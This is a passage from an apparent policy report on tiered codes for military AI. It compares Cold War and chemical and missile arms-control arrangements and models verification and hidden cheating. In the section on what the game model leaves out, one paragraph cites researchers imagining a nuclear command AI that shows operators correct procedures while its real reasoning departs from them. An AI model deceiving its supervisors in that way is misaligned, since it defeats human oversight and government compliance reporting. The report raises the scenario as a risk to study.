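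Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, whereas the two sides had spent about nine years negotiating the first START treaty, which dealt with long-range weapons. Both men had an unusual reason to hurry after a failed coup in Moscow in August raised the possibility that the central government would lose control of thousands of small nuclear weapons, some of them in restless Soviet republics. The weapons were also losing much of their military purpose as the Soviet army left eastern Europe.

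The initiatives provided no inspections, no agreed count of warheads and no meeting at which either side could complain. In the following decades, American officials said Russia had not carried out all of its commitments on ground-based weapons, while Russia said it had. Neither could prove its case to the other, and outsiders still disagree about how many tactical warheads Russia destroyed, though the number was certainly in the thousands.

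The withdrawals have outlasted the crisis that produced them, but both countries have been moving away from them. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile that it could put on submarines, which would reverse part of Bush's withdrawal. Russia kept a large tactical arsenal, and in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, about three decades after removing them from there. No treaty prohibited either decision, and New START would not have done so even if it had survived, because it covered only strategic weapons.

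### The code that states never joined

The European Union published a draft code of conduct for outer space in December 2008 and revised it several times. States would have agreed not to damage or destroy objects in space, with exceptions that included safety and self-defence. They would also have limited debris, notified each other of risky manoeuvres, and met regularly to discuss how the code was working.

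The EU's proposed code of conduct for space was never adopted. In 2015 the EU convened a meeting at the UN in New York that it hoped would produce a final text. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected that the negotiations had no mandate from the General Assembly, and the meeting ended without agreement. Some governments also disliked the self-defence exception because it seemed to them to permit attacks in space. Others felt that European officials had written most of the text before asking for their views.

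A shortage of common ground was only part of the explanation. Puscas describes a UN expert group that agreed by consensus in 2013 on voluntary measures to reduce misperceptions in space. The group said states are more likely to adopt measures developed in a multilateral framework. The EU's experience fits this claim, since its trouble began with a text that many participants did not regard as their own.

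In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Other states had no code under which to complain. The United States responded the next year with a much narrower pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by a large majority. The narrower rule won more support, but Russia and China, the two rivals whose tests most concerned Washington, voted against it.

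### What legal force changed

The best evidence that legal force mattered comes from the dispute over the 1980 naval review. Cifrino's warning about a breach gave the Pentagon a reason to attend that it would not have had if the meetings were purely informal. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had legal force without needing the US Senate's approval, as a full treaty would have, because it took effect as an executive agreement.

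Legally binding agreements have a mixed record. In 2023 Russia suspended New START but kept sending missile launch notices under another binding agreement. The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, also binding, committed the United States and the Soviet Union in broad terms to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it, later thought it only marginally useful. It gave officers very little practical guidance, whereas they could use the naval agreement to decide whether to fly over a ship.

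Legal force can also deter states from joining an arrangement. China opposed early versions of a code for chance encounters between warships because they referred to possible legal standing. In 2014 it accepted a non-binding version, along with the United States, Russia and 18 other countries. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary measures attract governments unwilling to stake their full credibility on a treaty. They add that officials can start small and make the measures more specific as the technology develops, but can also discard them more easily.

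### The seven cases compared

The table compares the arrangements on the same features. "Mutual benefit" means both sides had a practical reason to want the arrangement to work. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Arrangement | Concrete behaviour | Visible to the other side | Mutual benefit | Standing forum for complaints | States that mattered took part | Record by 2026 |
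|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 (binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force; reviews continued through several crises, at least until 2021 |
| Launch notices, 1988 (binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: consultations on request | Yes | In force; survived the end of New START |
| India–Pakistan lists, 1988 (binding) | Yes | Attacks, yes; omissions, often no | Yes | No | Yes | Exchanged every January since 1992 |
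| Vienna Document, 1990 (political) | Yes | Mostly | Not for Russia by 2022 | Yes | Yes, at first | Still exists; Russia withholds its data |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 (non-binding) | Yes | Partly | Yes, in 1991 | No | Yes | Largely carried out; now eroding |
| Hague Code, 2002 (non-binding) | Partly: "restraint" is vague | Launches, yes | Modest | Annual meeting, no complaints procedure | No: China and three others stayed out | Active |
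| EU space code (never adopted) | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Planned | No | Failed in 2015 |

The naval agreement is strong on every feature and the space code is weak on most, but the other cases are mixed. India and Pakistan have kept up their exchange for 35 years without a forum for complaints, while the Vienna Document had a detailed procedure but could not hold Russia to it. The Hague Code is still active even though some of the most important missile powers never joined. No single feature is enough to make an arrangement last, and a forum for complaints is evidently not necessary.

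More narrowly, the cases show that rivals can hear each other's complaints during a serious political crisis, as they did in Moscow in 1980, and can make deep cuts in their forces without a treaty. They also show that no transparency measure is likely to restrain a government that has already decided to attack, because it would have to reveal the information it most wants to hide.

The table's other patterns are only suggestive. Arrangements about visible conduct seem to have lasted better than those that relied on trust in hidden facts, and working meetings seem to have helped officers settle incidents before politicians became involved. But five yes-or-no features can be combined in 32 ways, so seven cases leave most combinations unobserved. These are also the cases diplomats remember, while many other proposals disappeared before anyone drafted a text. Including those would probably make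 the record look worse. An article for War on the Rocks describes successful confidence-building measures as rare.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. States may find it easy to write concrete rules about matters on which they already agree, in which case the rules would reflect low stakes rather than explain success. "Mutual benefit" is especially hard to assess, because people tend to infer it from an arrangement's survival. In 2021 an analyst might reasonably have entered "yes" under mutual benefit for Russia and the Vienna Document.

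### Lonergan on China and the Cold War precedents

In November 2026, the political scientist Erica Lonergan considered in War on the Rocks what the Cold War suggests about the new US–China dialogue on AI and its channel for reporting incidents. She argues that both should count as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between the two countries.

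Lonergan thinks American and Soviet experience can tell us something about the prospects for such measures, though the political setting and the technology create new difficulties and new opportunities. She describes the American and Chinese governments as facing a trade-off. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's five-year plan calls for taking the lead in science and technology. But both governments also worry about AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, unlike the United States, also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. This could add to the existing uncertainty over what the incident channel covers, because a Chinese official might want to include the spread of politically dangerous content.

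Her distinction between confidence-building and arms control fits most of the seven cases. The Federation of American Scientists similarly notes that the naval agreement did not change the size, weapons or structure of either fleet. Only the withdrawals of 1991–92 removed weapons. A tiered code would combine both kinds of measure. A duty to report a malfunction in a warning system would resemble launch notification, which has a good record. A ban on a class of AI systems would resemble arms control, and the naval precedent gives much less reason to expect a ban to last.

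#### Whether the naval model would work with China

Pedrozo opposed a US–China version of the naval agreement for reasons that would also apply to some AI proposals. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the world's oceans, but the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. Much of the harassment of American ships also came from Chinese law-enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships, which an agreement between navies would not cover. Private AI companies could create a similar gap. If a commercial model broke into a military network, the developer's government might deny responsibility under a code that applied only to armed forces.

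Pedrozo also argued that an agreement would give China's navy undeserved stature and that China was not a responsible state actor. These arguments are weaker, since an incidents agreement is most useful with a rival whose behaviour is worrying, as the Soviet navy's was in 1968.

The Stimson Center has a more basic objection to measures that depend on transparency. Even the superpowers found mutual transparency difficult, and China relies heavily on ambiguity about its capabilities and how it might respond to American moves. Beijing may therefore see a demand for information as a demand to give up part of its defence. Launch notices avoid much of this problem because the rival will see the launch anyway, but a list of the AI systems in a country's nuclear forces would not avoid it.

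Experience with direct US–China talks is mixed. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a permanent AI dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in attending. These conditions did not protect the maritime meetings, which Beijing cancelled in August 2022 when it suspended the military hotline. The talks resumed in 2024. The American decision to attend the Moscow review in 1980 is a better model, but it depended on officials in Washington keeping the meeting separate from the dispute over Afghanistan.

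Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes a different failure in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks with the "intent" of helping their own companies. The promise was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither country trusted the other to judge intent. The naval agreement avoids most arguments about intent, because a pilot who flies over a ship at mast height endangers it whatever he intends.

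#### Adapting the rules to machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the naval one, to create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The War on the Rocks article on uncrewed systems makes more specific suggestions. The United States and China could extend their existing air and maritime agreements to uncrewed craft, establish standard signals for these craft, agree not to put nuclear weapons on them, and create a way to indicate that an operator has lost control.

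That last idea would help with a problem the naval negotiators hardly faced. When two ships nearly collide, both crews can see what happened and film each other, but when an autonomous boat turns towards a warship, the warship's crew cannot see what caused the turn. A recognised distress signal would give the captain a reason to move away before firing. However, an attacker could send the same signal to get closer, so the captain would still have to treat the boat as dangerous until it stopped or changed course.

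After an incident, the most useful evidence would probably be in the owner's software logs. Shoker and colleagues point out that research on a model's safety is partly separate from research on its performance, so rivals can share some safety research without disclosing much about performance. A government might agree to show that a navigation program had failed while withholding how the boat identified its targets. Such a separation would be much harder for software that interprets nuclear warnings, because a rival could use an explanation of the error to cause it again.

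## Have tiered lists worked in earlier arms control?

Two arms control regimes have used tiered lists for decades, although none of the seven arrangements in the previous section sorted weapons into tiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and puts the most worrying chemicals on three lists, called schedules. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement from 1987, divides missiles, drones and their parts into two categories to guide export decisions.

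Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and North Korea has done neither. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India are among the MTCR's 35 partners. China is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Israel also follows them without being a partner. Pakistan and North Korea are not partners.

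### Three lists of chemicals

The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, sorts chemicals into three schedules based on their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 is mainly for chemicals that states have made as weapons, or their close relatives, with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a "significant risk" but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk.

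| List | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective use only; no more than 1 tonne per state; inspections |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | Declare sites that handle more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections above ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas used to make plastics | Declare sites that produce more than 30 tonnes a year |

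The Chemical Weapons Convention's criteria for its three schedules are no more precise than many clauses in AI codes. The properties of a Schedule 1 chemical "would" enable its use as a weapon, those of a Schedule 2 chemical "could", and those of a Schedule 3 chemical "might". But states only have to argue about these words when they decide whether to list a chemical. Once it is listed, a chemist can test a sample for it and a factory manager can weigh the stock.

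The amounts in the table come from OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and, for Schedule 3, from guidance to British companies in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The treaty also eases its rules for small amounts. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. States normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Since 1999, they have been able to send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical diagnosis without waiting, though it remains in Schedule 1, the top tier.

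The Convention's schedules mainly determine what states must declare and show to inspectors. A separate general-purpose rule defines chemical weapons. Under it, any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because cities need it to treat water, but a state that fills a bomb with chlorine breaks the Convention just as it would with sarin. A new poison is therefore illegal to use as a weapon even if the schedules have not caught up with chemical research.

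### Adding the Novichoks

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The general-purpose rule already prohibited such an attack. But the Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, so laboratories that studied them were not subject to the strict declaration and inspection rules for Schedule 1 chemicals.

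Amending the Convention's main text is very hard because a single negative vote can block a change. The schedules have an easier procedure, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV*. Any member can propose a change. The OPCW's director-general evaluates it within 60 days, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If no member objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. Otherwise the full conference of members decides. According to NTI, the Council needs only a two-thirds majority, so one country cannot block a proposal at that stage.

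The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed a change to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 16 October 2018, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. Russia made its own proposal, according to China Daily. Both went to the conference, so the attempt to have them accepted without objections must have failed. After what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling", the conference adopted both on 27 November 2019, adding Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

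This was the first change to the schedules in the Convention's history. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes "high levels of institutional stress" at the OPCW that year, as members fought over its work to identify who was behind chemical attacks. Washington and Moscow could still agree to move chemicals into the strictest tier, which is the best evidence in either regime that rivals can maintain a shared list. However, no industry stood to lose from the change, because these agents have almost no commercial use.

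An entry can also cover a family of related molecules, which makes it harder to escape the list by slightly altering a formula. The Indian National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Handbook on Chemicals* counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 newly added to Schedule 1.

### Two numbers for missiles

The MTCR's Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the factories that make them. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever the buyer's purpose. They may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances, but never for factories. Category II includes less sensitive parts and complete systems that can fly 300 km with a lighter payload. Governments decide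 on these exports case by case.

A Pentagon working group chose the two numbers in June 1983, according to an account by Richard Speier quoted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a CSIS paper by the missile specialist Tom Karako. A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group chose 300 km by looking at a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. It also suggested a limit based on accuracy, which the categories do not use. The two numbers turned a rough judgement about nuclear danger into limits that an engineer could check against a design. Karako writes that the threshold became a sort of international norm, vaguely acknowledged even by countries that breached it.

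Numbers like these don't measure what a weapon is for. A strict reading of the rules once blocked exports of Arrow 3, an Israeli missile-defence system that Germany is now buying, because somebody could in principle turn its booster into an offensive missile.

As a fallback, the guidelines extend the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. Exporters of other unlisted goods need permission if their government has warned them of such a use. Unlike the chemical rule, both provisions depend on what each exporting government suspects.

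Even Karako, who wants to remove much of the MTCR, credits it with helping to stop or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, though the 1991 war and UN inspectors were responsible for much of the result in Iraq. Iran and North Korea built missiles anyway and now supply Russia. The MTCR restricts only what its partners export, so the United States and Russia can build any missile they are capable of building for their own forces, subject to other agreements. Suppliers had an obvious interest in keeping missiles away from third countries, so the regime is weak evidence that they would accept tiers for their own forces.

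### How large drones moved down a tier

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone used for surveillance and air strikes, falls in Category I. As foreign manufacturers won customers, the United States tried to persuade its partners to change the rules. It circulated a paper in 2017 and proposed in March 2018 that some slower drones be treated as Category II. It revised the proposal several times, but the partners did not adopt it.

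On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration made a similar change on its own. It would treat selected Category I drones that flew slower than 800 km per hour, including the Reaper, as Category II (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The White House complained that the standards were more than three decades old and favoured countries outside the regime. Ford (2020) defended the change for the State Department in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, presenting it as a new way of implementing the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the policy, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners.

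The September 2025 change went further. The State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft with pilots. Because the MTCR guidelines exempt manned aircraft, this exempted drones from the presumption of denial without changing the international text. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an American official who wanted the United States to be "the premier drone provider" instead of Turkey and China. She also cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

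The MTCR guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned, so no other partner could overrule Washington. A single partner could in effect reclassify its own products, whereas the OPCW's members had to persuade each other before a chemical changed lists.

The American case went beyond commerce. Slow drones are a poor choice for delivering a nuclear weapon, and the Congressional Research Service notes that in two reports RAND played down the danger that such drones would help buyers build cruise missiles. Refusing a sale may also achieve little if the customer buys from China instead, which CSIS says puts fewer conditions on how buyers use its drones.

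Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. Seven years later Karako proposed something close to that, a presumption of approval for missile exports to close allies. He also described a bill in Congress that would end the presumption of denial for many of them. Neither the proposal nor the bill is American policy, but they suggest Van Diepen's concern was reasonable.

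Limits on South Korea's missiles came under the same pressure outside the MTCR. Its arrangements with the United States capped their range at 180 km in 1979. The cap rose to 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012, and the two countries dropped it in 2021.

Even so, the original numbers have proved hard to remove. An American rule of August 2026 eased controls on many civilian drones by raising a flight-time threshold from 30 minutes to 3 hours. The law firm Steptoe reports that the rule kept the stricter controls for drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The United States has found it easier to change how it treats Category I items than to change the definition of the category.

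### What would an AI list measure?

A chemist can identify sarin from a sample, and an engineer can estimate a missile's range from its dimensions, but inspecting a copy of a language model would not be enough to determine its tier. The same model could plan fuel deliveries in one headquarters and select targets in another, and an update could change how it does either.

The amount of computation used to train a model is the obvious substitute for range and can be measured, but it is a poor guide to nuclear danger. The EU's AI Act already uses it for civilian AI, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A small image classifier that looks for missile launches could fall far below that threshold and still be more dangerous than a huge model that writes personnel reports.

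Quantity is also little help in sorting military AI into tiers. The Convention can allow 100 grams of a nerve agent in a laboratory because that is much less dangerous than a tonne, but an armed force can copy a program as many times as its computers can handle. The MTCR's strictest rule, on factories, applies less clearly to AI because someone who obtains a model's full files can retrain it for a new purpose, which makes each copy partly a means of production.

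A list could instead name functions, such as assessing whether a missile launch has taken place or choosing targets for a strike. Both regimes use criteria beyond product names. Category I describes what a missile can do, and the general-purpose rule looks at what a chemical's owner intends. Capability would not sort military AI very well, because a capable language model could rank nuclear options even if no one ever asked it to. The table shows how a delivery planner and a warning classifier would be classified under each approach.

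| Change | List of products | List of capabilities | List of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the planner with a new version for the same job | Needs a new entry | Needs new tests | Same tier |
| Staff start using the planner to rank targets | Same tier | Same tier, if it could always do this | Higher tier |
| Engineers let the planner send orders to drones without approval | Same tier | Probably a higher tier | Higher tier |
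| Retraining makes the warning classifier less reliable | Same tier | Depends on the tests | Same tier |

Listing functions solves much of the problem that the same software can do different jobs. A list of functions would also need fewer amendments, which matters because AI companies can release several generations of models in the 20 months it took to add the Novichoks. But as the last row shows, a classifier can become much more dangerous while keeping the same function, so a code would also need to require new tests after each significant update.

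Functions are also easier to rename than chemicals. An official who wanted to avoid the duties for targeting software could say it "summarises intelligence", much as the State Department compared a drone to a fighter. Drafters could make this harder by defining functions through facts an auditor can record: what data the software receives, who sees its output, and what it can start without approval. A program that receives satellite warnings and sends its output to nuclear commanders would belong in the tier for warning systems, whatever its owner called it. An auditor inside the government could check this from network diagrams and access settings, but foreign governments usually could not.

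### A fallback and a way to ease the rules

The fallback rule for unlisted chemicals depends on the owner's purpose. AI would need a different test, because a government that installs a faulty warning classifier may sincerely want to prevent an accidental war. A better test would look at consequences. If the failure of an unlisted use of AI could plausibly contribute to a nuclear launch, the state would follow the rules for warning systems until the members of the code had classified that use. States would find this test harder to agree on than the chemical rule, since hardly any government will openly defend poisoning people.

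A code would also need an orderly way to loosen its rules. A ban on AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons resembles Schedule 1, since few governments want what it forbids. Targeting and decision-support software is more like the Reaper, because armed forces want it and companies want to sell it. If states could not agree to ease the duties on such software, some would ease them alone, as the United States did for slower drones after its partners declined to make an exception. The saxitoxin exception suggests a less damaging approach, in which states drop one duty for one well-defined use. For example, they could waive the independent check for a program that reviews old exercises, but keep the same software in its higher tier whenever it handles live warnings.

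## Why would a state keep to a tier its rivals cannot check?

A list of functions would classify AI by what it does inside warning centres, command posts and classified networks, where foreign governments can see very little. Inspections could reveal more, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risks of being inspected are the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons of any kind.

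### Too little information or too much

The two political scientists model a deal between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. It also has to leave the monitored state safe, because inspectors looking for banned weapons at a base may learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, the rival may gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping to the deal.

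Suppose a government will trust a ban on some use of AI in a rival's warning centre only if inspectors have at least a 40 per cent chance each year of finding a breach. If the rival can safely allow enough access for a 60 per cent chance, the two could agree on any level of access that gives inspectors a chance between 40 and 60 per cent. If the rival can safely allow only enough for a 20 per cent chance, no level of access would be acceptable to both.

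States can avoid the problem when their own satellites and spies can detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the great powers between the world wars limited large warships but not armies or air forces, and why most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor unaided. Their example of the opposite case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

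Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. That seems too optimistic, since the model treats each government as a single decision-maker and leaves out domestic opponents who can block an agreement. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets is more convincing, and it is particularly severe for AI in nuclear command. Coe and Vaynman expect the worst difficulties with things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and located near other secrets, all of which is true of warning software.

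### What outsiders cannot tell apart

In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses, such as an offensive cyber tool, is likely to be on both civilian and military networks. Even among military equipment, observers can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Under a tiered code, a rival would also have to know what the AI is allowed to do, which may depend on a hidden setting, as with the drone targeting aid.

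*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. It contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A tiered code would not have to control AI in general, but a narrower rule can be harder to check because inspectors have to look for one setting in one program instead of a whole class of equipment.

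Better monitoring technology will not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the same technology can make espionage more effective, which makes the monitored state less willing to accept monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how this can become a cycle. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying, and the rival's domestic critics then demand more intrusive access.

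Daley also argues that no technical test can establish how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections. States negotiating over AI might similarly leave out warning software and limit the agreement to the launch decision.

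### Why states wait

Secrecy can also stop states from negotiating in the first place. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, uses secrecy to explain why states usually restrict existing weapons instead of ones that might be developed. In Canfil's account, the leading state keeps its technology secret so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy on all sides makes it hard to judge how far behind the others are. By the time the leading state discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its advantage will be short-lived.

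Canfil supports the argument with data on agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. The argument fits Washington's public position on AI fairly well, since Trump has said that the United States is far ahead and intends to stay there. The fit is imperfect because companies publish a good deal about their commercial models, which gives each government some idea of the other's general progress. Each knows much less about what the other's armed forces have done with those models.

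A ban on AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons is an exception to the pattern Canfil describes, because no state is known to have such a system, so none has a lead to protect. But states already use AI for surveillance and targeting, and those that are ahead have an advantage to lose.

### A game with hidden cheating

A repeated game with invented payoffs can show how long a breach could stay hidden before the agreement stopped being worthwhile. In each period, two states receive 3 each if both keep to an agreed tier and 1 each if both ignore it. A state that cheats undetected receives 5. If its rival discovers the cheating after *k* periods, both ignore the tier from then on.

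Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating pays 5 for *k* periods and 1 afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4δ^*k*)/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds only when

δ^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds for six hidden periods, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but fails at seven, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48. The table shows the limit for other values.

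| δ | Payoff from hidden cheating | δ^*k* must be at least | Longest concealment the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods |

The second row could describe leaders who expect a war or a change of government to end the agreement soon. The third could describe AI that finds a rival's submarines. In the last row, cheating brings only a small gain, perhaps because the software is unreliable. If the payoff from cheating fell below 3, a state would comply even if nobody could catch it cheating.

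Cheating is rarely discovered at such a predictable time, so suppose that in each period the rival has the same chance, *q*, of discovering it. Cooperation then holds when *q* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 11 per cent if δ is 0.9. Fairly poor monitoring could therefore be enough, and Coe and Vaynman likewise find that monitoring never has to be perfect.

#### What the model leaves out

The game assumes that evidence of cheating is always clear. If a compliant state faced a 5 per cent chance each period of a false accusation that ended the agreement, cooperation would last only 20 periods on average. AI makes such mistakes more likely because an accident caused by faulty software can look like a deliberate breach.

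The model also depends on each government knowing what its own forces are doing. A contractor might add a function that moves a program into a higher tier and not tell the ministry that bought it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory add that an advanced AI model might deceive its supervisors. They imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators correct procedures while its actual reasoning does not follow them. A government could then sincerely report that it was complying when it was not.

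The game also leaves out the military information that monitoring reveals. Even when its condition is met, both states may cheat, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

The payoffs in the game are fixed, but cheating may become more valuable as technology improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both keep acquiring computers during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years of pause it would need less than six. As the pause continues, the other side therefore has less time to respond to a breach and needs more costly monitoring to deter one.

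In Gan's main example, the agreement is worthwhile to both sides for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last. A tier for warning software would be less sensitive to computing power than a pause on frontier models. But tiers for surveillance or cyber agents could have the same problem, because a secret improvement might quickly give one side a large advantage.

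### What a rival could see in each tier

Using the four nuclear tiers from the earlier section on human control, the table shows what evidence a rival might obtain without inspecting anything.

| Tier | What a rival could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch decision | Published doctrine and laws; perhaps crews taking part in exercises | Whether software could also give the order |
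| 2. Warning and advice | Written test procedures; explanations of false alarms that it noticed | Whether officers check alerts properly under pressure |
| 3. Communications | Announced drills that use the manual backup | Whether software could alter an order |
| 4. Maintenance | Serious accidents | Almost everything else |

The top tier has the simplest rule, but the evidence that states comply with it is among the weakest. Secrecy matters least in the bottom tier because rivals have little reason to care how a country schedules its repairs.

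Exercise notices are the easiest of these duties to check. Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises that involve AI, such as those with drone swarms, and afterwards share what they learned about safety. A rival could watch a large exercise by satellite and would know whether it had been notified. But it could not easily tell whether the drones used AI, so a government could avoid the duty by claiming that pilots were flying them remotely. A better rule would require notice of any exercise with more than a certain number of uncrewed aircraft, whatever software they used. Governments might then hold exercises just below the limit, as Russia and Belarus seemed to do with troop numbers in 2017.

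Published doctrine shows what a government has told its forces to do, and it is more informative when the government must also explain exceptions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a new American rule that requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Congress does not have to publish the notices, but a rival is more likely to learn of a waiver if the notice is unclassified than if it is secret.

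States could also exchange procedures for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Kahl proposes that the two countries share their principles and document their processes without sharing their code. A Chinese engineer could then judge whether the American procedure for a warning classifier would catch a common fault, without learning how to deceive the classifier. Perry World House notes that commercial testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. None of this would prove that the Pentagon had followed its own procedure.

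An incident report is most useful when the rival has already noticed something. If American radar operators saw Chinese forces go on alert and Beijing then reported a software fault, Washington could compare the report with what they saw. Washington could not know about a false alarm that Chinese officers had quietly corrected, and Beijing would have little reason to reveal one. Reports also have to be authentic. Kahl proposes that both countries promise not to use AI to imitate each other's official messages and agree on ways to verify text and voice.

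Sun Chenghao, another respondent, thinks states should have to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person supposedly in charge has little opportunity to intervene. A state could do this by inviting foreign observers to an exercise in which officers receive a false alert and have to reject it. The host could rehearse the exercise, but it would still show that the equipment allows officers to reject an alert.

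### What AI researchers could add

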